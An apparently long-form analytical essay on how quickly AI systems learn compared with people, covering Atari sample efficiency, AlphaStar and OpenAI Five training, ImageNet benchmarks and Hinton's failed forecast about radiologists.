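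Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) raised the median to 129% with *EfficientZero V2*, which they also extended to simulated robots. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) still listed it as the record holder. The method in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) trains several networks together. One network picks the best next action and another estimates that action's value, so that a single network's overestimates do not reinforce themselves. This method did slightly better than BBF on most measures, but its mean and median are below those of EfficientZero V2.

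| Program | Play per game | Median | Mean | Games above the tester (of 26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN (2015) | 925 hours | 96% | 220% | |
| Kaiser's program (2019) | under 2 hours | 14% | 44% | 2 |
| EfficientZero (2021) | under 2 hours | 109% | 194% | 14 |
| BBF (2023) | under 2 hours | 92% | 225% | 12 |
| EfficientZero V2 (2024) | under 2 hours | 129% | 243% | 15 |
| Controlled bootstrapping (2026) | under 2 hours | 105% | 180% | 14 |

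Judged by the median, programs have closed the whole 500-fold gap with people in the amount of play they need, mostly between 2019 and 2021. Progress since then has been slow.

In the score tables from Wang and colleagues and from Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox's *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026), at least one program trained on two hours of play beats the human tester at 18 of the 26 games. No program beats the tester at the other eight: Alien, Amidar, Battle Zone, Frostbite, Hero, Ms. Pac-Man, Private Eye and Seaquest. The best results on these range from about 1% of the human level in Private Eye to about 67% in Battle Zone.

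Programs can master at least some of these games with more practice. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) reports that MuZero, with no two-hour limit, scored more than 100 times the human level in Alien. EfficientZero V2 reached 19% of the human level in its two hours. Late rewards may be part of the difficulty. On Procgen, a different set of games, the 2026 controlled-bootstrapping method improved most where points come often and struggled in games such as Maze and Heist, where the player has to do a lot before scoring.

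The choice of games also makes the programs look better, because the 26 exclude games that need advanced exploration or memory. Schwarzer and colleagues ran BBF on 29 more games and found them significantly harder. Across all 55, BBF reached roughly the same level after two hours of play as DQN did after 256. BBF thus still needed less than a hundredth as much play, though DQN at that point was not strong at the harder games.

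### What the savings cost in computing

These programs take more hours to learn than the tester did. EfficientZero needs seven hours on four GPUs to learn from less than two hours of play, and BBF takes about ten hours on half of one GPU. Both use the extra time to train repeatedly on the same frames, in effect substituting computation for more play.

The computing needed for higher scores rises quickly. Feigenbaum and colleagues combined five BBF networks into one program and compared it with a single BBF, both at a reduced setting of two updates per decision. The combined program raised the interquartile mean score from 84% to 96% but used about eight times as much computing. Making one network five times larger used 14 times as much computing and lowered the score to 72%.

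Sample efficiency has little practical value for Atari itself, because simulated play is fast and needs little computing. The system described in *PlayTrain* (Truong, Ying and colleagues, 2026) trains programs on simple copies of Atari games at more than a million frames a second on one machine with four GPUs. At that rate, DQN's 39 days of play would take about three minutes. Sample efficiency matters where nobody can speed up the practice, and Ye and colleagues give robots and healthcare as examples.

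Some tasks lie in between, such as the football game *EA SPORTS FC 25*, whose training version runs only about three times faster than real time. In *Human-Like Goalkeeping in a Realistic Football Simulation*, Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2025) trained a goalkeeper for the game using repeated study and network resets like BBF's, along with recordings of the game's existing goalkeeper. Their goalkeeper outperformed the existing one in less than a day, while a standard method took four days to match it. This fourfold saving is far smaller than 500-fold, but it shows that the techniques are useful outside the benchmark they were developed on.

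### Why people start fast

Two hours is generous for a person, who can often play a new game sensibly within a minute. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) examined why. The first experiment used a small game in which a robot climbs ladders to reach a princess. Nobody told the players the goal, and the only feedback came when they finished. Forty people took just under a minute on average, or about 3,000 key presses. Another forty played a version with unfamiliar textures in place of the recognisable pictures and took about two minutes and 6,500 key presses. A reinforcement learning program designed to seek out novelty took about four million actions in either version.

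The main experiment used a larger game, in which the player has to fetch a key and take it to a door. A different group of 120 people played each version.

| What the designers changed | Average time | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Plain coloured blocks replace the pictures of objects | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Background textures make it hard to see where one can walk or climb | 4.7 minutes | 10.7 |
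| Misleading pictures, such as coins and ice cream for dangers | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |
| As with the background textures, but platforms and ladders no longer look alike | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 |
| Decoy blocks everywhere, so that real objects don't stand out | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| All the visual clues hidden at once | 20 minutes | 40 |

The underlying game was the same in every version. With all the clues hidden, people wandered almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the layout. Many others gave up, so the 20-minute average probably understates how hard the game had become.

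The most general knowledge helped players most. Knowing that a key opens a door was less useful than expecting that things which stand out are worth investigating, or that things which look alike behave alike. Dubey and colleagues point out that infants acquire this knowledge roughly in order of importance. Babies have a basic notion of objects by two months and group things by similarity at three to five months, but they don't recognise individual objects quickly until around 18 to 24 months.

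Dubey and colleagues ran their program on disguised versions of the smaller game to check that the disguises had not simply made the screen more confusing. The program did about as well as before, except when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike. It then took nearly twice as long, probably because image-processing networks have a built-in assumption about visual similarity.

*Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis et al., 2021) describes a program, EMPA, that was given some of this knowledge. EMPA assumes from the start that a game consists of objects, physics, agents and goals. It keeps a set of possible theories about what each kind of object does, seeks out objects whose effects it doesn't yet know, and plans using the most probable theory. If one theory holds that red squares are deadly and another that they are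 harmless, a single collision can show which is right, whereas DQN would have to adjust its values over many collisions.

Tsividis and colleagues recorded people learning new Atari-style games and compared their progress with that of a program, EMPA. EMPA learned within minutes of play, about as efficiently as the people did. This is good evidence that suitable prior knowledge can let a program learn at human-like speed. But people designed these games for other people, so EMPA's assumptions were likely to fit. A program might not start so well in a field where nobody knows in advance what the relevant objects are.

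### Is the comparison with people fair?

One reply is that all such comparisons are unfair to the program. Like the teenager learning to drive, the tester had years of relevant experience, while DQN began with random weights. On this view, the 925 hours should be compared with a lifetime of experience, and no longer look excessive.

In Dubey's experiments, hiding the visual clues made people about 11 times slower, which supports prior knowledge as part of the explanation. But in the small game, the program needed about 1,300 times as many actions as people did, so the hidden knowledge may account for only part of the gap. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different games, and the players still knew that things fall, that arrow keys move a character and that games have goals. The Atari 100k results are also evidence that prior knowledge isn't the whole explanation.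 EfficientZero started from random weights, like DQN, and reached a similar typical score with one five-hundredth of the play. Much of DQN's inefficiency was therefore a fault in the method that researchers fixed within about six years.

This weakens the argument that general AI will learn slowly because narrow systems have needed far more examples than people. Atari programs needed far more play than people in 2015, but now they do in only some games.

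The fairness of the comparison matters less for predicting how soon a system could do a new job. A company that needs the job done does not care whether a system learns quickly because of a better method or because of earlier learning. Like a person, a general system would start with prior knowledge, as today's language models do when they meet an unfamiliar game. Its developer has to pay for the earlier training only once and can then copy the result, whereas each person has to learn separately. Because the Atari programs started from nothing, they probably understate how quickly such a system would learn a task that resembles what it already knows.

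Prior knowledge can also mislead. People took longer with the misleading pictures than with plain blocks that gave no clues. Dubey and colleagues built another small game with a princess in plain view and extra rewards hidden in the empty space around her. Thirty people went straight to the princess, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

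## StarCraft II and Dota 2: thousands of years of simulated play

StarCraft II and Dota 2 are video games with professional players. In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's bases. Dota 2 has two teams of five, and each player controls a single character, called a hero. Like Go, both games can be run entirely on a computer and have a clear winner, but they lack other conditions that made Go quick to learn. Players see only the parts of the map near their own units, so they have to guess what the opponent is doing, and play continues while they think.

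The games are also much longer. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report that a game of Dota 2 takes about 20,000 decisions, compared with 80 moves in chess and 150 in Go. Their program chose among 8,000 to 80,000 actions at each decision, while a Go player has about 250. StarCraft II allows roughly 10²⁶ actions, because a player can give hundreds of commands to any group of units and aim them at any point on the map.

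Standard reinforcement learning methods that had worked on Atari games failed at first on StarCraft II. In *StarCraft II: A New Challenge for Reinforcement Learning*, Vinyals and colleagues (2017) found that programs using these methods played small practice scenarios about as well as a novice but made no significant progress on the full game.

### How AlphaStar learned

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes how DeepMind first trained AlphaStar to imitate people. The team trained a network to predict players' actions in 971,000 recorded games from the top 22% of players, then refined it on 16,000 games won by much stronger players. With this imitation training alone, AlphaStar outranked 84% of players on the game's official online ladder.

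AlphaStar then trained by reinforcement learning. It received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and it learned to estimate its chances of winning partway through a game. When a stretch of play turned out better than estimated, training made the actions in it more likely. Unlike AlphaZero, AlphaStar did not search ahead, because it could not see enough of the map to work out exactly what an action would lead to.

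Simple self-play has a weakness in StarCraft, which resembles rock-paper-scissors in having no single best strategy. A program that plays rock learns to switch to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock, and forgets at each stage how to beat what it played earlier. Vinyals and colleagues therefore trained 12 programs, or agents, in a league:

- Three main agents, one for each of the game's three playable races, tried to beat everyone.
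- Three "main exploiters" played only against the main agents, to find their weaknesses.
- Six "league exploiters" looked for strategies that nobody in the league could beat.

The league regularly saved frozen copies of the agents as extra opponents, almost 900 in all. A main agent played more often against the opponents it struggled to beat. Each opponent was weighted by (1 − x)ᵖ, where x is the agent's win rate against it. If p is 2, an opponent that the agent beats half the time has a weight of 0.25 and one that it beats 90% of the time has a weight of 0.01, so the agent plays the harder opponent 25 times as often.

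After 27 days of this training, AlphaStar was in the top 0.5% of players, and after 44 days it outranked 99.8% of them. It could beat "all but the very best humans", as Scientific American put it, so it was not superhuman in the way AlphaZero was.

An earlier version of AlphaStar had beaten the professional Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0 in December 2018, partly because it could act faster. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) reports that professionals usually peaked at 200 to 350 actions a minute during battles, while AlphaStar reached almost 500 or more in every win over MaNa, with perfect accuracy. DeepMind limited how fast the final version could act and made it view the map through a movable camera, as people do.

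These training times leave out most of the development time. DeepMind and Blizzard, the game's maker, announced their project in November 2016, almost three years before the final result. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, StarCraft programs as a group took about 21 years to get from beginner to high professional level.

### What the human games contributed

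Vinyals and colleagues tested how much AlphaStar depended on human data by training versions with less of it. They rated each version on an internal scale where the game's built-in "very easy" opponent scores 418 and its "elite" one scores 603.

| Use of human data | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, with no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
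| The same, plus a penalty for departing from human-like play | 1,400 |
| The same, plus rewards for following strategies from human games | 1,540 |

Without human data, the program could not match even the very easy opponent. Reinforcement learning also added little to imitation until the penalty kept the program using human strategies. A program that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse when it first tries aircraft, so ordinary trial and error teaches it to stop trying them. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), published alongside the paper, concluded that a program without prior knowledge had "almost no chance" of finding successful strategies.

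The experiment does not quite establish that, because each version trained on one map with one race, for 10 billion steps, about a twentieth of a main agent's training in the full run. It does show that human games saved a very large amount of practice. This is encouraging for a general system wherever people have left detailed records of their work, but the records have to be extensive. The human games AlphaStar learned from came to about 18 years of play, assuming ten minutes a game.

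### 200 years or 60,000?

Two very different figures circulate for how much AlphaStar played. DeepMind's January announcement of the version that beat MaNa, *AlphaStar: Mastering the Real-Time Strategy Game StarCraft II* (2019), said that each agent in the training league experienced up to 200 years of play in 14 days. Fortune's *Artificial intelligence can now beat nearly everyone at video game StarCraft 2* (2019) gave the same number for the final version, but that version trained for 44 days with twice as many chips per agent. At the earlier rate per chip, each agent would have played for about 1,260 years.

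The technical details in the final paper imply a similar total. Each agent's training system processed 50,000 steps a second and used each step twice, and a step covered about 0.37 seconds of the game. Over 44 days, that comes to roughly 1,100 years of play per agent, or 13,000 years for all 12.

The figure of 60,000 years makes sense only as a total for all the agents in the earlier league, since no single agent played for that long. Reaching it would take 300 agents with the full 200 years each. DeepMind's chart of that league shows agents numbered up to 600, so this is possible. But new agents branched off from existing ones, so adding up their years may count the same experience more than once.

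### OpenAI Five and Rerun

OpenAI's Dota 2 program, OpenAI Five, learned through self-play without imitating human games, but its designers supplied human knowledge in other ways. They rewarded it for things like collecting resources as well as for winning, and Berner and colleagues report that these extra rewards were important. Hand-written rules also decided the order in which heroes bought items and learned abilities. The program could play only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and OpenAI removed items that let a player control several units at once.

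Training ran from June 2018 to April 2019 but totaled only 180 days, because the team sometimes stopped or went back to an earlier version. It used 770 petaflop/s-days of computing (about 6.7 × 10²² operations), roughly a fifth of what OpenAI later used for GPT-3. The program processed about a million steps a second, each covering 0.13 seconds of play, so it accumulated tens of thousands of years of experience.

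On 13 April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the Dota 2 world champions, two games to none. OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days. It won 7,215 of 7,257 games, 3,140 of them because opponents abandoned the game. Twenty-nine teams won the other 42 games, so some of them beat it more than once.

The ten months included a lot of engineering. When the team changed the program's design or the publisher changed the game's rules, OpenAI adapted the existing network to the new version instead of restarting. It did this more than twenty times and called the procedure surgery. Berner and colleagues estimate that restarting after each major change would have stretched the project to 40 months.

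Once the design was final, OpenAI trained a new program, called Rerun, from scratch. It used 150 petaflop/s-days, about a fifth of the computing used in the first run, and won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. (The paper says Rerun took two months, although the dates listed, 18 May to 12 June, are less than four weeks apart.) The skill therefore required far less training than the first run used. But OpenAI could not have started with Rerun, because it learned which design to use from the first run, so the months of changes during that run count as development time.

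### Larger batches and longer horizons

Berner and colleagues also tested how much extra hardware speeds up learning. They made each batch, the amount of play used for one update, eight times larger, which took about eight times as many machines. Early in training, the program then needed only about 40% as many updates to reach a given skill level. It learned faster but used about three times as much computing to reach the same level. The team estimated that Rerun would have taken five months with the smaller batches.

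A single practice game could take up to two hours to run, so waiting for each game to finish could have limited the program to one update every two hours. OpenAI's machines instead sent in data after every 34 seconds of play, and the program used the network's estimate of future reward in place of the rest of the game. Long tasks therefore do not always mean long waits between updates, if the learner can judge unfinished work reasonably well.

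The data had to be fresh, however. A delay of a few minutes between playing and learning slowed progress significantly, and using the same data two or three times could halve the speed of learning. The Atari programs that learn from two hours of play depend on reusing data heavily, so the same approach may not easily reduce the amount of play this kind of system needs.

Another experiment tested how far ahead the program could usefully look. With γ again as the discount on later rewards, Berner and colleagues define the horizon as

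H = T / (1 − γ)

where T is the 0.133 seconds between decisions. A reward that lies H seconds ahead counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. They took a skilled program trained with a horizon of three minutes and continued its training with longer ones. Its win rate rose up to the longest horizons they tried, of 6 to 12 minutes, though the gains shrank. That is thousands of decisions, far more than in a game of Go. It is still very short compared with the months that pass before a manager learns whether a new product was a good idea, and the experiment started from a program that already played well.

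### Does AlphaStar show that AI learns too slowly?

Some sceptics regard AlphaStar as evidence that general AI is far away. They deliberately overestimate human practice by assuming that a professional has played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35, which adds up to 23 years of experience. On the 60,000-year figure, AlphaStar needed more than 2,500 times as much. The sceptics hold that general intelligence requires learning quickly from little data, because jobs keep changing and most work leaves few usable records. Therapists, for example, rarely record their sessions. More computing can't supply experience that nobody has collected, so the sceptics conclude that general AI requires new methods.

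The ratio of 2,500 compares one person with a whole league. One final AlphaStar agent played for about 1,100 years, roughly 50 times the person's 23 years. A professional might more realistically have practised for 20,000 hours, which raises the ratio to about 500. The league's total is better compared with the total for everyone who plays StarCraft, since professionals also learn from strategies that other people invented. AlphaStar was very inefficient by any of these measures, but that reflects the methods of 2019, and programs that play Atari games have since shown that such gaps can close.

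The sceptics' point about change is harder to answer. MaNa lost five games to AlphaStar, then beat a newer version in January 2019 by exploiting a flaw in how it managed its units. That version had trained for only a week and was new to using the camera, and Korzekwa suspects that these handicaps mattered more than any lasting flaw. The later ladder test did not settle the matter, because AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the test did not directly measure how well people could exploit AlphaStar in repeated play.

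OpenAI Five did cope with one change, a move to a new version of Dota 2 eight days before it beat OG. But at its usual rate, it could play more than a thousand years' worth of games in eight days, so it adapted quickly only in calendar time, not in the amount of experience.

People who expect fast learning reply that simulated experience is quick to generate. AlphaStar played its 1,100 years of games in 44 days. A trained agent was also easy to copy. Each AlphaStar agent ran on one consumer graphics card, and if a thousand copies were made, the training would average about a year of play per copy.

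This reply works well for games, but both sides need further assumptions about tasks without a simulator. Sceptics must assume that a general system would need about as much practice on a new task as AlphaStar did, even with better methods and extensive earlier learning. AlphaStar is weak evidence for this, because it had no earlier learning outside StarCraft. Their opponents must assume that earlier learning will replace most of the practice, or that a system can get enough practice in the real world.

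Records of human work could help too. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023) proposes a benchmark for learning StarCraft II from recorded games alone. But its dataset covers more than 30 years of play, and few occupations have comparable records.

Berner and colleagues suggest only that their methods could solve any continuous two-team contest that a computer can simulate in hundreds of thousands of copies at once. *Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions* (2021) likewise identifies the number of samples required as an obstacle to using reinforcement learning for real problems such as self-driving vehicles.

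These projects gathered experience quickly by playing many games in parallel, not by running each game fast. OpenAI ran its practice games at about half normal speed because it could then fit slightly more than twice as many on its machines. AlphaStar's agents each played 16,000 games at once, and those games also ran slower than real time, since they added up to 1,100 years of play in 44 days. In principle, a program that answered 10,000 customer calls at once could gather 1,100 years of real experience in 40 days. The company would have to accept many badly handled calls while the program learned, and work such as running a factory offers far fewer chances to practise in parallel.

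A simulator can also provide information that would be hidden in a real situation. AlphaStar used information about the opponent's concealed units to estimate its chances of winning, but only during training. In one test, programs trained with this information won 82% of their games on average, and those trained without it won 22%. A program learning from real business negotiations would rarely find out what the other side had been willing to accept.

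## Image recognition and radiology: from benchmark to job

A game-playing program can calculate its own feedback from the score or the result. Photographs have no score, so people have to supply the right answers in advance. Researchers call this supervised learning. The network takes in the pixels of an image and gives a probability for each possible label, and training adjusts the weights to reduce

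loss = −log(probability given to the correct label)

If a photograph shows a barbershop and the network gives "barbershop" a probability of 10%, the loss is about 2.3. At 90% it is about 0.1. With 1,000 possible labels, each answer carries up to ten bits of information, while a win or a loss at Go carries at most one. The network also gets feedback immediately, because people have already labeled every photograph.

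ImageNet, the best-known collection of labelled photographs, dates from 2009 and grew to more than 14 million images. Its builders collected candidate images from Flickr and other search engines, then paid crowd workers to pick the ones that matched each category. From 2010 to 2017 an annual competition used part of the collection, with about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. Programs could make five guesses for each test image, and the result counted as an error only if all five were wrong.

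### The fall in error, and the human figure

*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) lists the winners' error rates:

| Year | Winner | Error with five guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Methods from before deep learning | 28.2% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton introduced AlexNet in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. One variant had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The network trained for five to six days on two consumer graphics cards. It had 60 million weights, a lot to learn from 1.2 million labels, so the team also trained it on shifted and mirrored copies of each photograph. Without these copies, it fitted the training images too closely and would have had to be much smaller.

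The human error rate that ResNet is often said to have beaten in 2015 is about 5%, and it comes from one person. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that untrained people did badly, mostly because they didn't know which of the 1,000 categories existed, so the researchers relied on two annotators who practised first. One practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 test images at about one a minute and had an error of 5.1%, against 6.8% for GoogLeNet on the same images. The other practised on only 100 images and had an error of 12%.

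The better annotator practiced for perhaps eight hours, while the networks trained on 2,400 times as many images. As with the Atari tester, much of this gap reflects earlier learning. The annotator already knew what a barbershop looks like and mainly had to learn the list of categories and some unfamiliar breeds of dog. The annotators' screen also showed 13 example photographs for every category, which the practice figure doesn't include.

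### From 29 hours to 75 seconds

ResNet-50, a widely used version of the 2015 winner, became a standard test of training speed. Yamazaki, Kasagi and colleagues (2019), in *Yet Another Accelerated SGD*, list the records up to their own:

| Hardware | Images per update | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| 8 GPUs | 256 | 29 hours |
| 256 GPUs | 8,192 | 1 hour |
| 1,024 GPUs | 32,768 | 15 minutes |
| 2,048 GPUs | 65,536 | 6.6 minutes |
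| 2,048 newer GPUs | 81,920 | 74.7 seconds |

All these runs reached about the same accuracy. Training time fell by a factor of 1,400, but total GPU time fell only from about 230 hours to 42, and the last run used faster chips. Most of the speedup came from doing more of the work in parallel. Making 90 passes through the training set takes about 450,000 updates at 256 images per update, but only 1,440 at 81,920. Yamazaki and colleagues could not make the updates much larger, because the network then had too few steps to learn from and its accuracy fell below the standard target.

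The computing needed to reach a fixed score also fell. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, trained a series of networks until each matched AlexNet's accuracy. By 2019 the best one needed 44 times less computing than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Better chips would have given a gain of about 11 times over the same period, and the two gains multiply.

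The factor of 44 depends partly on how long AlexNet was trained. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the images, and stopping there would have reduced the gain to 30. EfficientNet-b0, the most efficient network, used half as much computing per pass and needed 22 times fewer passes, matching AlexNet after about four. Each pass still covered the same 1.2 million labelled photographs, so Hernandez and Brown measured a saving in repetition and computing, not in the number of different examples a network needs.

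Labeling images now takes longer than training a network on them. At one image a minute, the trained annotator would have needed 20,000 hours, or about ten working years, to label a training set that a network can learn from in 75 seconds. Crowd workers were faster because they only had to say which photographs in a grid showed a given thing. For a general system, fast training is therefore most useful in fields where many answers already exist.

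### How long AI takes to cross the human range

People who expect sudden AI progress often argue that the gap between weak and expert human performers is small compared with the whole range of possible skill, so AI should cross it quickly. AI Impacts has checked this in several fields and found that the time AI takes to cross the gap varies by a factor of ten.

| Field | Range | Time to cross |
|---|---|---|
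| English draughts | Beginner to superhuman | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner to high professional | About 20 years |
| ImageNet | Untrained person to trained person | 3 years |

The first two rows come from summaries that AI Impacts (2020) published together, and the third from its *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020). Hernandez and Brown measure the time from a benchmark's release to human-level scores. Their figures vary even more, from 15 years for a set of handwritten digits to seven years for ImageNet and nine months for GLUE, a language test.

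The estimate that AI took three years to cross the human range on ImageNet depends heavily on whose scores define that range. AI Impacts set the lower end by asking five people to try the task, and their median error was 19%. It set the upper end using the annotator who scored 5.1%. If it had used the other annotator's 12% instead, the crossing would have taken about a year, since the 2013 winner had an error of around 11%. Russakovsky and colleagues also estimated that the two annotators would have missed only 2.4% of the images they both labelled if a correct answer from either had been enough. Programs did not reach that level until 2017, so by that standard the crossing would have taken five years. These comparisons are rough because the annotators saw different samples of images.

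The range between untrained and expert performance is also narrow because nobody spends a career sorting photographs into ImageNet's categories. Its "expert" is someone with a few hours of practice, whereas a draughts champion has played for decades. The three years AI took to cross this range are therefore weak evidence that it crosses the range quickly in skilled professions. By AI Impacts' count, image classifiers had already taken more than 14 years to match an untrained person.

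All of these times measure a field's progress across many programs. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* found that AlexNet, often described as a sudden breakthrough, was no more than ten years ahead of the field's earlier trend. That trend rests on only two years of competition results, so the finding rules out only a very large jump.

### The rebuilt test set

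A benchmark score is supposed to show how well a program would do on new images of the same kind. To test this, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They took photographs uploaded to Flickr in roughly the same period as the originals, gave crowd workers nearly the same instructions, and picked ten images for each of the 1,000 categories.

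Every model was less accurate on the new images, usually by 11 to 14 percentage points when allowed a single guess. The best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2% with one guess and from 96% to 90% with five. The five-guess drop is equivalent to about five years of progress.

One possible explanation was that researchers had spent years tuning their models to the old test images. In that case, the newest models should have lost the most. Instead the ranking barely changed, and the scores fitted a line:

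new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 percentage points

A model that scored 70% on the old test would thus score about 57.5% on the new one, and a model that scored 80% would score about 68.6%. A ten-point gain on the old test corresponded to a gain of about eleven points on the new one, so the progress was real even though scores on the old test were too high.

Recht and colleagues suspected that the new images were slightly harder. They had recorded each image's selection frequency, the share of crowd workers who agreed that it showed the given category. They built another test set from the images with the highest agreement, and models scored about two points higher on it than on the original. Accuracy could therefore vary by 14 points depending on how the researchers chose the images, even when all the labels were correct.

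Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced much of the drop to an error in matching the two sets. Suppose you try to match a pile of two-headed coins by flipping each coin in an ordinary pile ten times and keeping those that come up heads every time. The coins you keep have the same record as the two-headed ones, but they are still ordinary coins. Similarly, some of the new photographs had high agreement among ten workers by luck. When 40 workers judged each image, average agreement was 85.2% for the old set and 80.7% for the new one. Correcting for this left only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop unexplained.

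A later analysis, *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024), attributes a substantial part of the drop to photographs that show several objects. If a picture shows a desk, a keyboard and a computer mouse but the official label is "computer mouse", a model that answers "desk" is marked wrong.

Tests on people gave a different result. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) trained five people for the task and accepted more than one correct label per image. The five did as well on the new test set as on the old one, while every model did worse. If the new photographs were simply harder, the people should have done worse too. The results are compatible if the new images are a little less clear in ways that affect networks more than trained people. In that case, some of the drop reflects a real weakness in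 what the networks learned.

The benchmark's labels are unreliable. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled all 50,000 images in the set that researchers normally use for testing. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and that a third of the images showed objects from more than one category. One image labelled "pier" showed a suspension bridge. Another, labelled "Saharan horned viper", showed a sidewinder, a very similar snake, which the team identified by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

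Correcting the labels raised the score of GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, from 72.5% to 77.6%, while EVA-02, a specialist image model, stayed at about 91.4%. But on the single-category images where the old and new labels disagreed, GPT-5.4 matched the new label 46% of the time and EVA-02 only 36%. This is probably because specialist models had partly learned the dataset's mistakes and quirks, which raises their benchmark scores but doesn't help them on other tasks.

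Incorrect labels don't explain all the remaining errors. *When does dough become a bagel?* reviewed the mistakes the best models still made and found that nearly half were not really mistakes, but that 40% were obviously wrong to a human reviewer.

ImageNet scores are a good guide to which model has learned more, but they don't reliably predict how well a model will do on images from other sources. Scores changed by several points on a new test set even though researchers tried to keep everything the same. A hospital that buys a program trained on another hospital's scans doesn't try to match the original conditions, and its scanners and patients may differ a great deal.

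### Hinton's forecast

Geoffrey Hinton, one of AlexNet's three creators, told a machine learning conference in Toronto in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though The New Republic also quotes him as saying "It might be 10 years".

The evidence for this was mostly the record above. A network had beaten the human score on ImageNet the year before, and reading a scan looks like the same kind of task. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, recalls that the argument seemed compelling and that neither of the other two AI researchers on stage objected.

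Both deadlines have now passed, and radiologists are in demand. The Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, has increased its radiology staff in Rochester, Minnesota, by 55% since 2016, to 400, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. The American College of Radiology expects the supply of radiologists to grow by another 26% over 30 years. The average US radiologist's salary was $571,000 in 2025 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Eight years after the forecast, a trainee physician wrote in The New Republic that the shortage of radiologists was the worst in history and that some centres were months behind on scans. The trainee knew people who had chosen other careers because of such predictions.

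Hinton conceded the error in May 2025. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that he said he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expects AI and radiologists to interpret most scans together. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* quotes him as saying that AI is making radiologists "a whole lot more efficient".

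Gans separates Hinton's prediction about how well AI would perform from his advice about how many doctors to train. The advice was clearly bad, but it could have been bad even if the prediction had been right, because a hospital may still need radiologists when software reads some scans better than they do. Faster reading may even raise demand for radiologists, if doctors order more scans once results come back sooner. Staff numbers and salaries are therefore good evidence about the advice but weak evidence about how fast the software learned.

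### Slow learning or slow adoption?

By 2023, people usually attributed the failure to rare conditions, differences between hospitals, and the parts of the job that don't involve reading images. Only some of these explanations involve slow learning.

Rare conditions are the clearest case. ImageNet has roughly 1,000 training photographs per category. If a disease appears in one scan in 50,000, a hospital group would have to collect 50 million scans to get 1,000 examples. A trainee radiologist can learn to recognise the same disease from a textbook description and a few pictures. This is a problem of sample efficiency, which more chips do not solve. Self-driving cars face a version of it with unusual events on the road. A general model trained on the textbooks might need far fewer scans, although GPT-5.4's score on ImageNet suggests that broad knowledge does not automatically make up for specialist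 training.

Differences between hospitals are partly a learning problem too. The rebuilt ImageNet test suggests that a program could lose accuracy at a new site even if its designers made no obvious mistake. Engineers may be able to fix this by retraining the program on local scans, and the training itself might take minutes. But doctors would have to label those scans, and for some of them the right answer is known only after a biopsy or months of follow-up, so getting the labels could take much longer than the training.

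Radiologists also advise colleagues on which scan to order, discuss results with them, and carry out procedures such as biopsies. Nobody tried to teach these tasks to programs trained to find tumours, so the programs did not fail to learn them. Success on ImageNet was never evidence about these tasks, and Hinton effectively admitted this in his later explanation.

Regulation and liability can delay the use of a program that has already learned its task. A regulator may want a trial that takes years, and a hospital needs to know who is responsible if the software misses a cancer. These obstacles can be overcome. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, a program that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease, to give a result without a doctor interpreting the image. But the program performs one narrow task on one kind of image, which is far less than a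 radiologist's job requires.

For most scans, a radiologist still usually works with the software. Sweden has tested this in breast screening, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In a randomised trial of more than 80,000 women, AI sorted the scans by risk, and one radiologist read most of them while two read the riskiest. Kristina Lång's team reported in 2023 that this cut the reading work by 44% and found at least as many cancers. Smithsonian Magazine also cites a 2026 Swedish study of AI-assisted screening.

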